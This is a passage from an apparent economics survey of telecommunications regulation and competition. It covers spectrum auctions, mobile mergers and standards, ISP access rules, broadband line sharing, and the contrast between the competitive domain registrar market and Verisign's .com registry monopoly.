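The FCC reserved one set of licences, the C block, to help small firms, but much of that spectrum lay unused for years and then went to large ones. Winning bidders could pay in instalments but soon fell behind, and in 1997 the government was still waiting for much of the $10 billion they owed (Congressional Budget Office, *Impending Defaults by Winning Bidders in the FCC's C Block Auction*, 1997). One of them, NextWave, went bankrupt and fought the FCC in court for almost ten years over its licences. A case summary by Silicon Flatirons (2018), a technology policy centre at the University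 of Colorado, describes how the FCC auctioned the licences again while the case continued. The buyers included one company 80% owned by AT&T and another 85% owned by Cingular, a large operator. NextWave eventually won in the Supreme Court, gave some licences back for $5 billion and sold others to Verizon for $3 billion.

The FCC paper found no sign that buyers of privately sold cellular licences passed the price on to customers, as some people feared operators would do after auctions. The outsider's licences in New York and Los Angeles were sold in 1990, and from 1991 to 1994 the buyer charged no more than the rival that had received its licence for free. This fits the theory of sunk costs, which predicts that a firm that has already paid for a licence will set the price that earns it the most, whatever the licence cost.

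### Mergers

The United States had six national operators in the early 2000s. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, Sprint and Nextel merged in 2005, and T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, which left Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile. Verizon also bought Alltel, the largest regional operator, in 2008. The authorities allowed these deals, usually after the companies agreed to sell some assets.

Gruber (2002), in *Endogenous Sunk Costs in Mobile Telecommunications*, adds spectrum to the sunk-cost account. More spectrum, or technology that fits more calls into the same spectrum, leaves room for more firms. The American record fits this fairly well. Firms entered as soon as the FCC released more licences, so the market could have supported more than the two firms allowed earlier. The later mergers suggest that the market could not support six national networks for long, or at least that the owners could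 make more money with fewer.

The early licences still affect which carriers remain. Verizon and AT&T grew largely out of the Bell companies that received free licences in the 1980s. T-Mobile grew out of companies that bought theirs at auction.

### One standard or several

Europe and the United States swapped policies on mobile phone standards between the first and second generations. For the analogue phones of the 1980s, the United States required one standard, AMPS, while European countries chose several, and a phone from one country often did not work in another. Neil Gandal, David Salant and Leonard Waverman describe this split in their 2003 work on wireless standards. For the digital phones of the 1990s, European governments agreed on one standard, GSM, and reserved spectrum for it. The FCC let each operator choose, and four standards came into use in the United States.

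Mobile networks connect to each other, so a subscriber can call any phone, whatever standard it uses. The network effect is therefore weaker than it was for the unconnected telephone companies of 1900. A common standard mainly lets customers use their phones abroad and keep them when they change operator. It also lets manufacturers spread their costs over more phones. But a government may pick the wrong standard and keep a better one out of the market.

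The broadest test is Gruber and Verboven's *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (2001), which covers 140 countries with 94% of the world's population from 1981 to 1997. They assumed that the number of mobile phone users follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills up. They then estimated how far each country's rules shifted its curve.

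- **Standards.** Countries with competing analogue standards added users more slowly, by about 6 to 7 percentage points a year in the most detailed estimates. The effect disappears in one of their other specifications. For digital phones the estimates point the same way but are too imprecise to rely on, because only 8 of the 87 countries with digital service had more than one standard.
- **Entry.** Competition between operators sped up adoption, and the effect was more than twice as large for digital phones as for analogue ones. Analogue networks had so little capacity that a new firm could not add many customers. Most of the gain came in the first year, and where a rival entered later, growth rose even before it arrived. Gruber and Verboven think that operators were rushing to sign up customers who would later find it hard to switch.
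- **Delay.** Countries that issued their first licence late caught up slowly. The estimates imply that the effect of the delay would last until about 2002. That date is a projection, since the data stop in 1997.

A country that expected high demand might both license early and allow competition, and the estimated effect of the rules would then include some of the effect of demand. Koski and Kretschmer warn of a related bias in *Entry, standards and competition*, because countries that launched digital service early differ from those that launched late. They still found that a single standard sped up the launch and spread of digital phones, but that operators sharing a standard competed less aggressively on price than operators with different ones. The weaker price competition is a little surprising, since a shared standard makes it easier for customers to switch. Perhaps firms with incompatible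 systems compete harder at the start because each customer they win is more likely to stay.

Just over 35% of Americans had a mobile phone in 2000, according to the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*, while Italy, Finland and Britain all had more than 60 subscriptions per 100 people. Standards explain only part of this gap. Americans usually paid to receive calls on a mobile phone and paid nothing extra for local calls on a home phone, so a mobile phone was a worse deal for them than for most Europeans.

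The rules also affected equipment makers. GSM gave manufacturers one large market, and Nokia and Ericsson, already strong in the Nordic countries, became world leaders. In the United States, Qualcomm, a small Californian company, persuaded some operators to adopt its own standard, CDMA, in which many calls share the same band and the phone separates them by code. Qualcomm would have had far fewer customers if the FCC had required GSM. CDMA later became the basis of third-generation mobile phones, including the European version. Mobile phones spread faster in Europe, but the American approach preserved a technology that both regions ended up using. By the fourth generation, operators in both regions had moved to a single standard, LTE, without the FCC requiring it.

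### Rules that favour competition

Governments also influence competition after issuing licences. For example, they can require number portability, which makes switching operators easier by letting customers keep their phone numbers. Faccio and Zingales (2018), in *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry*, used a United Nations agency's survey of telecom rules to compare 148 countries. They scored each country by how far its rules favour competition, leaving out the questions that measured competition itself.

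Number portability was associated with a market share 4 percentage points lower for the two largest operators, a data plan $10 a month cheaper and a profit margin 4 points lower. Higher overall scores were also associated with modestly lower concentration, with a score one standard deviation higher corresponding to an HHI one-seventh of a standard deviation lower. Israel raised its score from 17.5 to 52 out of 88 between 2010 and 2012, and revenue per user fell by 33%. Faccio and Zingales found no evidence that such rules reduced investment or quality.

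Governments that challenge the operators may differ from others in many ways. Faccio and Zingales partly addressed this by following the same countries over time. The link with concentration then became stronger and the link with prices somewhat weaker.

The best-known estimate in Faccio and Zingales's paper, that Americans would save $65 billion a year at German prices or $44 billion at Danish ones, is also its weakest. They took the gap in revenue per customer, subtracted $250 a year for the phones that American operators subsidized, and multiplied the rest by 233 million customers. But they had picked Germany and Denmark because both countries scored almost the same as the United States in the survey, so the rules it covers cannot explain the gap. They suggest that weaker merger control explains it, though they concede that this is hard to prove. American service was also better, with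 23% of connections using 4G in 2013, compared with 3% in Germany. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Adding a Warning Label to Rewheel's International Price Comparison and Competitiveness Rankings* criticizes a different price ranking for ignoring such differences in quality, income and costs, and much of that criticism applies to this estimate too.

Politics may explain why mobile phone rules differ between countries. Faccio and Zingales (2022) report that rules favour competition less in countries where operators have closer ties to politicians. Operators that already hold licences have a reason to want weak competition rules and the money to lobby for them.

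### Four operators or three

Most European countries have three or four national operators, and the companies want permission to merge where there are four. They argue that Europe has dozens of operators while the United States has three, and that smaller firms can't afford to invest in new networks. Mario Draghi's 2024 competitiveness report for the European Commission also called for easier mergers, and the Commission began to revise its merger guidelines in 2025. Britain had already let Vodafone and Three merge, which reduced its operators from four to three in 2025. In October 2025 Orange, Bouygues Telecom and Free offered €17 billion for most of SFR, the other French operator, but its owner rejected the offer.

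The evidence on mergers between mobile operators is mixed. Padilla, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Post-Merger Effects and Concentration Studies*, concluded that mergers in Austria, Ireland, Germany and the United States had little or no effect on prices and often improved quality. They work for Compass Lexecon, a consultancy that advises companies on mergers. Frieden (2024), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Selective Statistics About Our Great Wireless Marketplace*, notes that all three American operators had recently raised prices, and found no evidence that T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint had helped customers. The price rises alone are weak evidence that the merger hurt customers, because general inflation was high in those years.

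Denmark and Germany are a closer comparison. A planned merger would have reduced the number of Danish operators from four to three, but the companies abandoned it in 2015 after the Commission objected. A similar merger in Germany went ahead in 2014. Between 2013 and 2015, revenue per connection fell by 28% in Denmark and 20% in Germany, compared with 3% in the United States. The larger fall in Denmark is consistent with the view that a fourth operator keeps prices down, but data from two countries over two years are not enough to settle the question.

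The claim about investment is also uncertain. Gros and Magliano, in a policy brief from Bocconi University, point out that American operators may appear to invest more per subscriber only because they cancel unused SIM cards sooner, which lowers their subscriber count. They compare investment with revenue instead and reach a different conclusion.

Authorities that approve a merger sometimes try to create a replacement for the lost competitor. When T-Mobile bought Sprint, American regulators arranged for Dish, a satellite television company, to build a fourth network. Dish's parent company agreed in 2025 to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX. Germany had more success, but slowly. A new company, 1&1, launched a fourth mobile network in 2023 with spectrum from a 2019 auction, nine years after a merger had left the country with three networks.

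## The early internet: inherited telephone rules and thousands of access providers

Unlike mobile operators, internet service providers (ISPs), the companies that connect homes and businesses to the internet, did not need a licence from the FCC. By the autumn of 1998 the United States had almost 6,000 of them. The ISPs themselves were nearly unregulated, but they depended on the telephone companies' lines, and the FCC had spent three decades writing rules about who could use those lines and at what price.

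### Basic and enhanced services

In 1966 the FCC opened an inquiry into computers that customers reached by telephone, three years before the first computers joined the ARPANET, the military research network from which the internet grew. The FCC had to decide whether to regulate companies that sold computing over telephone lines, and how to treat telephone companies that wanted to sell it too. In *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, Oxman (1999) traces the agency's answers through three rounds, known as the Computer Inquiries. Oxman was an FCC lawyer, so his praise for the agency deserves some skepticism, but his account of the rules is clear.

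The FCC decided in 1971 not to regulate data processing, because the business had many sellers and no obvious barriers to entry. But it restricted telephone companies, which could deny good lines to rivals or use money from their monopoly service to undercut them. They could sell computing only through a separate company, and they had to treat that company and its competitors equally.

By 1980 many services mixed transmission with computing, so the FCC created two new categories. A basic service only moved information from one place to another. An enhanced service used a computer to change the information, add to it or let the customer work with stored data. Carrying a call to a voicemail system is a basic service, for example, while storing the message is an enhanced one. The FCC regulated basic services but not enhanced ones. In the third round of rules, which began in the mid-1980s, it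 replaced the separate-company requirement with accounting rules and other safeguards. Telephone companies still had to sell basic transmission at published prices to anyone who offered an enhanced service.

ISPs counted as enhanced providers. They needed no approval to start, and the telephone company could not refuse them lines. After the Carterfone decision and the registration scheme that followed, their customers could plug in any maker's modem, the device that sends computer data over a telephone line.

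The FCC did not design these rules for the internet. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the inquiries contributed to the internet's success but did not create it. The economist Shane Greenstein (2008), in *Economic Experiments and Neutrality in Internet Access*, calls the competition among ISPs "an unintended but happy accident" of the older rules.

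### No charge by the minute

Long-distance companies paid the local telephone companies at both ends of a call an access charge for every minute. Enhanced providers also used local lines for traffic that crossed state borders, but in 1983 the FCC exempted them from these charges. They could instead buy ordinary business lines at a flat monthly price, with no charge for incoming calls.

A small ISP rented a set of these lines, attached a modem to each, and leased a faster connection to a larger network. Customers dialled in with a local call, which usually cost an American household nothing extra. Because customers were not all online at once, several could share a line. At ten customers per line, an ISP with 500 customers paying $20 a month would need 50 lines and take in $10,000 a month.

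Access charges would have ruined this business. In the late 1980s they would have cost an ISP about $5 for each hour a customer spent online, or $100 a month for 20 hours. Even at a later rate of three cents a minute, the charges for 20 hours would have been $36 a month, nearly twice the subscription price.

The FCC meant the exemption to be temporary and proposed ending it in June 1987. Most of the Bell companies, some state regulators and some consumer groups agreed, because they thought ordinary telephone customers were paying the enhanced providers' share of the network's costs. Providers and computer makers answered that the charges would damage a young industry. Opponents called the proposal the "modem tax" and sent thousands of letters, according to Tedium (2023). The FCC dropped the proposal in *Amendments of Part 69* (1988), saying that other rules for the Bell companies were about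 to change and that adding the charges then could disrupt the industry. It reserved the right to revive the proposal, but in 1997 it kept the exemption again, according to a later FCC rule notice, *Common carrier services*.

The exemption had drawbacks. Richter (1998), writing for a research institute that served state regulators, compared it to the tax break for home mortgages and pointed out that it influenced who would win and lose in telecommunications. Richter also thought it might be delaying faster networks, because it made ordinary telephone lines artificially cheap for data.

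Britain offers a rough comparison. British households paid by the minute for local calls, including calls to an ISP, and a line that carried one megabit a second could cost an ISP $64,000 a year, far more than in the United States. Oxman reports that American ISPs earned over $15 billion in 1998, while all of Europe's earned $4 billion. Incomes, computer ownership and telephone competition also differed, so the exemption alone does not explain the gap. Britain did not lack providers either. Freeserve, which launched in 1998, charged no subscription and made its money from a share of the call charges. Metered calls probably reduced the time people spent online more than they reduced the number of ISPs.

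### The public backbone

An ISP also needed a backbone, a long-distance network that links local networks. From the mid-1980s the main one in the United States was NSFNET, paid for by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research. NSFNET's acceptable use rules barred most for-profit activity and extensive private business. In June 1990 the NSF widened the permitted purpose from scholarly activities to research and education. According to *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, a message on an internet history mailing list, that small change made it easier for providers to sign up customers.

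The ban covered only the backbone, and it encouraged private companies to build alternatives. Commercial networks could not send ordinary business traffic over NSFNET, so in 1991 they set up an exchange to pass it to each other directly, as the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* describes. As a result, several private backbones were already running when the NSF was ready to retire its own.

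Letting businesses onto the network and ending the subsidy were separate decisions. Stephen Wolff, who ran the NSF's networking division, called the first commercialization and the second privatization at a 1990 workshop, according to a report in the RFC Editor's online archive of internet technical documents. Congress settled the question of commercial use with a law in 1992.

Privatizing the NSFNET backbone could have produced a single dominant firm. IBM, MCI and Merit, a group of Michigan universities that operated NSFNET, had set up an organization called ANS in 1990 to run the backbone, and ANS also sold commercial access to it. Rivals complained that public money had given ANS a head start. The NSF chose not to pass the backbone to one successor. In 1994 it made awards to Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore to run exchange points where any backbone could connect to the others, according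 to Merit's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019). The NSF closed its own backbone in April 1995 and left the networks to negotiate their own terms. Analysys Mason's *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet* finds that the arrangements from that handover are still in place.

### Thousands of small providers

The best account of the market that followed is Greenstein's *Commercialization of the Internet* (2001). He and Tom Downes used directories of local telephone numbers to map ISPs across the country.

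| | Autumn 1996 | Autumn 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| ISPs in the directories | over 3,200 | just under 6,000 |
| Local numbers for dialling in | over 14,000 | over 65,000 |

By 1998 more than 92% of Americans could reach seven or more ISPs with a short local call, and no more than 5% could reach none. *Universal Service in the Digital Age* (Greenstein 1998), which uses a different measure, reports that just under three quarters had easy access in the spring of 1997 and about 15% had only costly access. New communications networks rarely spread so evenly. Small local firms provided most of the access in rural areas. In 1996 almost all the providers in rural counties with fewer than 50,000 people were local or regional, and some were computer shops that sold access as a sideline.

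America Online (AOL) served nearly half of the households with internet access. A firm with 50% of a market adds 2,500 to the HHI on its own, so by that measure the market was highly concentrated even with thousands of sellers. But AOL's size did not stop others from entering. AT&T launched a heavily advertised national service in 1995 and won a million customers, yet no shakeout followed and small firms kept entering.

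Greenstein partly credits the inherited telephone rules for the thousands of access providers. The FCC had settled how an ISP could connect to the telephone network before most ISPs existed, and treating them as enhanced providers made the business cheaper and simpler. Telephone prices also made the business local. Telephone companies usually charged by the minute for calls of more than about 30 miles, so an ISP needed a telephone number near its customers, and a firm in a small town could serve neighbours whom national companies had ignored.

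Greenstein gives at least as much credit to low costs. A few hundred customers could support an ISP, the equipment was already on sale, and people who had worked in university computer centres knew how to run it. Reason adds that operators of bulletin boards, small dial-in services for exchanging files and messages, could become ISPs with little money or new expertise. Greenstein also considers the NSF lucky because the World Wide Web appeared just as commercial use began. He thinks email alone would have drawn many customers, but more slowly.

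In the first section's formula, N = √(S/F), the technology kept the sunk cost F low and the web made the market size S large. The telephone rules mattered because a local monopoly controlled an input that every entrant had to buy, and could have raised each entrant's costs whatever the technology.

### Backbones begin to concentrate

Telephone companies had to connect with each other on reasonable terms, but internet backbones had no such rule and exchanged traffic under private contracts. Networks of similar size usually exchanged traffic for free, which they called peering, while a small network paid a larger one to carry its traffic. Larger networks had more bargaining power because they had less to lose from a disconnection. If a backbone with half of all customers cut off one with 5%, the small network's customers would lose access to half of the internet, while the large network's customers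 would lose access to 5% of it. In 1997 UUNET, the largest backbone, told many smaller providers that they would have to start paying.

UUNET's owner, WorldCom, then tried to buy its main rivals. When it merged with MCI in 1998, American and European authorities made MCI sell its internet business first. In October 1999 WorldCom agreed to buy Sprint as well. The Justice Department put UUNET's share of traffic among the 15 largest American backbones at 37% and Sprint's at 16%, so the merger would have raised the HHI by 1,184 (twice the product of the two shares). American and European authorities opposed the deal, and the companies abandoned it in mid-2000. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and a glut of fibre-optic cable drove down the price of carrying traffic. Merger control was an ex ante intervention, because it came before one firm controlled the market, and it was much quicker than the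 lawsuits against AT&T.

### From seven providers to two

The access business changed when homes moved from dial-up to broadband. A dial-up customer could call any ISP in the local calling area, but a broadband connection runs over a particular company's wire. Telephone companies provide broadband through DSL, which uses the frequencies on a copper line that voice calls leave empty. The signal fades within a few miles, so a rival needs equipment inside the telephone company's local exchange and the use of the customer's line. In 1999, as one of the 1996 Act's leasing duties, the FCC imposed line sharing, which required a telephone company to lease those spare frequencies to a rival while the telephone company kept the voice service.

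Cable companies never had such a duty. In 2002 the FCC ruled that cable internet was an information service, the newer legal name for an enhanced service. The ruling covered the wire as well as the service on it, so cable companies could keep other ISPs out. Meanwhile, a court faulted the FCC for ignoring competition from cable when it ordered line sharing, and in 2003 the FCC began to phase out that requirement. In August 2005 the FCC gave DSL the same status as cable internet, which ended the telephone companies' obligation under the Computer Inquiries to sell the underlying transmission to independent ISPs.

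| Type of access in the US | Duty to carry rival ISPs | Usual choice for a home |
|---|---|---|
| Dial-up, late 1990s | Yes, over ordinary telephone lines | Seven or more ISPs |
| Cable broadband | None, apart from one merger condition | The cable company |
| DSL, 1999 to 2003 | Yes, including line sharing | The telephone company, and some rivals in cities |
| DSL after 2005 | Mostly gone, though rivals could lease a whole copper line | The telephone company |

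Greenstein (2008) found that most homes and small businesses had no more than two broadband suppliers, a cable company and a telephone company, and that thinly populated areas had at most one.

The change in technology explains part of this. The Cato Institute (2005), which favours light regulation, published an article arguing that nobody could reproduce the dial-up model in broadband because independent ISPs added little to the service. The history of cable partly supports this. Cable companies first worked with an outside firm, @Home, and later took over the business, though the rules for them had not changed. Rosston (2006), in *The Rise and Fall of Third-party High-speed Access*, attributes the decline of independent providers to changing costs for cable firms and changing regulation for telephone companies.

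Hazlett and Caliskan's *Natural Experiments in US Broadband Regulation* compares DSL, whose sharing rules changed, with cable, which was free of sharing duties throughout. DSL gained ground on cable after 2003, which suggests that the sharing duty had discouraged telephone companies from selling DSL. But prices and advertising were also changing, and the number of subscribers does not measure how many firms a household could choose from.

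Other countries kept requiring telephone companies to lease their lines to rivals, and they ended up with more internet sellers. In Britain, the regulator pressed BT to put its local network into a separate division, Openreach, in 2006. The number of lines that rivals leased grew from a few hundred thousand to more than five million by the end of 2008. In France, the internet provider Free used leased lines to sell internet, telephone and television together for €30 a month. In Japan, Softbank used them to undercut NTT, the former monopoly, from 2001. American households in those years usually had only one DSL seller.

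The evidence on broadband take-up is less clear. The United States ranked 15th in the world for broadband subscriptions per person in June 2007, according to the book chapter *The First Two ICT Eras*. The chapter names Denmark, the Netherlands, Switzerland, South Korea and Norway as the leaders in fast, affordable broadband. But Switzerland did not require its telephone company to lease lines until that year, and South Korea's early growth came largely from companies that built rival networks. A review that Harvard's Berkman Center wrote for the FCC in 2010 concluded that sharing rules had helped most of the leading countries. Grajek and Röller's estimates for Europe suggest that such rules reduced investment. Verizon began to build fibre to American homes soon after the FCC exempted new fibre from sharing, which fits their result.

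Some firms that started on leased lines later built or bought their own networks. Free laid fibre and in 2012 became France's fourth mobile operator. Softbank bought a Japanese mobile network in 2006. Both used the sharing rule to enter the market and no longer needed it once they were large.

New technology has recently given American homes more choice of internet supplier. Scherer and Kane (2025), in *Broadband Convergence Is Creating More Competition*, argue that fixed wireless (home internet delivered by radio) and low-orbit satellites now compete with cable and fibre. They write for a Washington think tank that wants lighter regulation. Even if they are right, many homes had only one or two suppliers for about twenty years.

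### The official standard that lost

The protocols that computers use to exchange data could also have decided which firms led the market. In the 1980s most governments in rich countries backed OSI, a set of protocols from the International Organization for Standardization. From August 1990 the US government required federal agencies to ask for OSI when buying new networks. Western European governments also tried to mandate networking standards but failed. The internet's own protocols, TCP/IP, became dominant anyway, and the US government dropped its requirement in 1995.

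OSI products arrived late and were expensive, while TCP/IP already worked and anyone could use it for free. Each new network that adopted TCP/IP made it more useful to the next, a network effect of the kind in Arthur's model. The federal requirement was too weak to reverse this, because it applied only to government purchases and agencies could obtain waivers. European governments had more success with the GSM mobile standard because an operator could not transmit without a licence, whereas a company could connect computers without anyone's permission.

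Government purchasing still helped TCP/IP. The Defense Department moved the ARPANET to it in 1983, and Greenstein (2001) notes that every version of Unix, the operating system most universities used, supported it because of the department's requirements. The NSF then used it for NSFNET. Early purchases by users who needed a working network had more effect than a formal mandate. Nobody owned TCP/IP, so its success gave no firm the power to charge rivals or exclude them.

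### Section 230

The 1996 Telecommunications Act also included Section 230, which stops courts from treating a website or an ISP as the publisher of what other people post. In 1995 a New York court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under that ruling a company took on more risk by removing harmful posts than by ignoring them. Section 230 removed that problem and saved new sites the cost of checking every post or defending each one in court. The saving probably mattered most to small firms, since large ones can afford lawyers.

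The law did little for internet access providers, thousands of which entered the market because lines were cheap. It does not cover copyright or federal crimes. It protects the largest and smallest platforms equally and does not require them to work with each other, so a new social network still has to win users away from one where their friends already are. In 2000 the European Union gave websites weaker protection, which a site can lose if it knows about illegal material and leaves it up. The same American platforms lead in Europe, although they may have grown large at home first, under the stronger protection.

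## Domain names: one industry, two rules, two outcomes

When the NSF retired its internet backbone, several competing networks replaced it. But the NSF had already given the job of registering internet names to one company, Network Solutions of Virginia. A domain name, such as example.com, stands in for a computer's numerical address. A registry keeps the master list of all names with a given ending, such as .com, and registrars sell those names to the public. Each ending needs a single master list, because two lists could give the same name to different owners, but any number of registrars can add names to that list.

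Network Solutions at first was both the registrar, which sells domain names, and the registry, which keeps the master list of them. Since 1999 any qualified firm has been able to become a registrar, while one company, Verisign, has kept the .com registry. The product, customers and period are the same, so this is close to a controlled comparison, although the two jobs differ technically. The .org and .net registries help address that difference, because ICANN, the nonprofit that took over the management of names from the US government, let other companies bid to run them.

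### A five-year contract

The National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals in 1992, and Network Solutions won the registration work. The *NSF Cooperative Agreement* (1993) covered the company's costs plus a fixed fee, about $4.2 million in all, and was due to expire in September 1998. The company could not charge users without the NSF's approval.

The number of domain names grew from 7,500 at the start of the contract to more than 2 million by September 1998 (National Science Foundation, 1998). In 1995 the NSF let Network Solutions charge $50 a year for each name, a fee later cut to $35, so a small research-support contract became a monopoly over a commercial product.

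Nobody had settled who owned the master list. In a news story copied to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, an NSF spokeswoman said the agency had not determined whether the list belonged to Network Solutions. A company spokesman said Network Solutions did not intend to share .com, which he compared to Microsoft's DOS software. He welcomed competition only in new domain endings.

### Opening the registrar business

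In October 1998 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the agreement, made Network Solutions let other companies sell names. *Amendment 11 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1998, ICANN copy) required the company to build a shared registration system, through which competing registrars could add names to the same registry on equal terms. The amendment also required a cap on the wholesale price, based on cost plus a reasonable return, and let existing customers change registrar without changing their domain name, much as number portability lets people keep their phone number when they change mobile operator.

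Registrars could enter the market cheaply. According to ICANN, 31 companies applied for the five places in the trial. A registrar paid $2,500 to apply, $5,000 a year for accreditation and $10,000 once for software. It also paid $9 a year for each name to Network Solutions, which had wanted about $16, as Patience reported at the time. The fee per name soon fell to $6.

The trial began in April 1999. ICANN (1999) reported that 98 companies had qualified by December and that there was no limit on the number. A survey published on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, counted 168 registrars in 2003, and Vumetric's *Security Concerns Boosted VeriSign's Dot-Net Bid* (2005) put the figure above 400. These counts probably overstate the number of real competitors. Each registrar gets the same number of connections to the registry, so firms that specialize in grabbing expired names have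 set up many registrars to get more.

Market shares are a better measure. ICANN's *com/.net/.org Registrar Market Shares* (2001) shows that Network Solutions had 91.7% of names at the end of 1999 and 52.9% a year later, while the HHI fell from about 8,400 to about 3,050. By 2003 Network Solutions' share was 25.9%, according to *Registration Counts by Category and Registrar*, and the HHI was roughly 1,000.

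New customers were the first to choose other registrars. Network Solutions' share of new registrations fell from 70% in the last quarter of 1999 to 35% in the same quarter of 2000. Large companies were much slower to leave. *Alternative Perspectives on Registrar Market Share* reports that Network Solutions still had 83% of the names of Fortune 1000 companies in 2002, compared with 39% of all names. For a large company, saving a few dollars a year was probably not worth any risk to its web address.

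Retail prices fell from a fixed $35 a year to less than $10 in many cases by 2005, according to Vumetric. With a wholesale price of $6, the registrar's share fell from $29 to less than $4.

The early leader did not keep its lead. GoDaddy qualified in December 1999, after 88 other companies, and had 6.5% of names in 2003. It now has about 52.4 million .com names (webhosting.today, 2026), just under a third of the total and about four times as many as its nearest rival. The market has become more concentrated again, but an entrant leads it, and buyers can still choose among many sellers.

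| | Registrars | The .com registry |
|---|---|---|
| Rule since 1999 | Open to any accredited firm | One operator, with renewal by default since 2001 |
| Number of firms | 1 in early 1999, over 400 in 2005 | 1 |
| Incumbent's share | 92% in 1999, 26% in 2003 | 100% |
| Price per name per year | $35 before competition, often under $10 by 2005 | $6 in 2000, $10.97 since November 2026 |

Cheaper computers could explain some of the fall in retail prices, but the registry's computers became cheaper too, and its price did not fall after 2000.

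### How Verisign kept .com

Verisign bought Network Solutions in 2000 and inherited an agreement that ICANN and the Commerce Department had negotiated in 1999. The agreement let Verisign run .com, .net and .org until November 2003, and for four more years if it sold either its registry or its registrar business by May 2001. ICANN wanted the sale because it doubted that internal barriers would stop the registry from favouring its own registrar.

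In April 2001 ICANN agreed to let Verisign keep its registrar business, dropping an earlier requirement to leave it. Verisign would also have a right to renew the .com contract if it met certain conditions, as ICANN (2001) announced. In exchange, it would give up .org at the end of 2002 and compete to keep .net. ICANN considered registrar competition strong enough by then to justify trading the requirement for some competition among registries. Verisign spun off the Network Solutions registrar in 2003 anyway, but kept a lasting right to the .com monopoly.

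The price of a .com name has since closely followed the contract terms. A 2006 contract let Verisign raise the price by 7% in four of every six years, and by 2012 it had reached $7.85. The Commerce Department then froze it. In 2018 the Trump administration lifted the freeze, describing the change as "market-based pricing flexibility" (quoted in CircleID's *U.S. Government Extends Its Cooperative Agreement With Verisign*, 2018). Verisign could again raise the price by up to 7% in each of the last four years of every six-year period, or 31% in total. The price was still $7.85 in early 2020 (Kastrenakes, *com prices could rise for the first time in eight years*).

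Verisign has never passed up a permitted price increase, according to *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed* (Murphy, 2026), although it held prices for a time during the pandemic. The latest increase raised the price from $10.26 to $10.97 on November 1, 2026. Domain Name Wire (2026) calculates that it could reach $13.42 by the end of the current cycle. With about 170 million .com names, the extra 71 cents brings in roughly $120 million a year.

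Since 2000 the price has risen slightly less than American consumer prices, but Verisign's operating margin in 2025 was 68%, among the highest of the large American companies in the S&P 500. For 2026 the company expects revenue of about $1.74 billion and operating income of about $1.18 billion, according to MarketBeat's *VeriSign Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). That leaves operating costs of about $560 million, or roughly $3 for each .com and .net name. *A Call for .Com-petition*, from the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, estimates that a price cap with a 10% margin would be less than half the current price. Verisign's figures are consistent with that estimate.

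### Is a registry a natural monopoly?

The OECD's *Generic Top Level Domain Names* explains that names must be unique, so each ending, such as .com, needs a single registry, which gives that registry some monopoly power. But this doesn't settle which company should run the registry, for how long or at what price. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz argued that where only one firm can serve a market, firms can still compete for the right to be that firm. A government can award the contract to whoever offers customers the lowest price.

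ICANN opened .org to applications from new operators in 2002. Eleven organizations applied to replace Verisign, and ICANN chose the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the development of the internet. A new operator took over more than two million live names at the start of 2003, and .org kept working. Verisign's experience was therefore useful but not essential, at least for a registry of that size.

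The contest for .net is a better test of price because Verisign won it, so the operator stayed the same. In 2005, ICANN had Telcordia, a telecommunications consultancy, evaluate five bidders, and Telcordia found that all five could run the registry. According to the extract published by Netcraft, Verisign's lead over the runner-up, Sentan, was not statistically significant, and either would pose minimal risk. Some critics questioned Telcordia's impartiality because of its past business ties.

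In July 2005 the price of a .net name fell from $6 to $4.25, as *VeriSign Gets Go-Ahead on .net* reported. The new price included a 75-cent fee for ICANN, so Verisign received $3.50, or 42% less than before. The price of .com, which ICANN had not put out to tender, stayed at $6. Costs can't explain why .com was more expensive, because it had several times as many names over which to spread its fixed costs.

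| Date | .com | .net |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2005 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| July 2005, after the .net tender | $6.00 | $3.50 |
| November 2026 | $10.97 | $10.91 |
| March 2027 | $10.97 | $12.00 |

The prices in the table exclude ICANN's fee. The later prices show how quickly the benefit of a single tender can disappear. ICANN has never put .net out to tender again, and the contract lets Verisign raise the price by up to 10% a year. In August, Verisign (2026) announced an increase to $12.00, which will make .net more than three times as expensive as it was after the tender, and more expensive than .com.

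Verisign may also have bid unusually low in 2005 to stop a rival from gaining the experience to challenge it for .com. The $3.50 price is therefore weak evidence of what it cost to run a .net name, but better evidence that Verisign would accept much less when it could lose the contract.

The same thing happened to .org, where the new operator also gained the right to renew. ICANN removed the cap on .org prices in 2019. Within months the private equity firm Ethos Capital offered $1.135 billion for the registry, which the Internet Society had won without paying. ICANN blocked the sale in 2020. An independent panel later ruled that ICANN might have to restore the cap, Murphy (2021) reported.

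### Could other endings discipline .com?

Some economists expected competition between endings to hold down prices as a tender would. The economist Dennis Carlton argued in a report for ICANN (2009) that new endings would create competition for .com. This argument has some merit because Verisign must charge the same wholesale price for new names as for renewals. If it raised prices to exploit existing owners, it could lose new customers to other endings.

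In practice this has been a weak restraint. An evaluation for ICANN (2004) of the first new endings, such as .info and .biz, found that they barely affected market share and prices, although their operators showed that new firms could run registries well. ICANN approved more than a thousand further endings from 2013, but in late 2024 .com still had 156.7 million names, against about 20 million for the next largest ending, China's .cn. Despite years of price increases, the number of .com and .net names grew by 6.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Verisign Q3 2026* (2026).

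The main reason is probably that a business can change registrars and keep its name, but if it leaves .com it has to change its web and email addresses and tell all its customers. An extra 71 cents a year is trivial by comparison. Verisign will also run .web, one of the new endings that people thought most likely to rival .com, after financing the winning $135 million bid in a 2016 auction.

### Renewal by default

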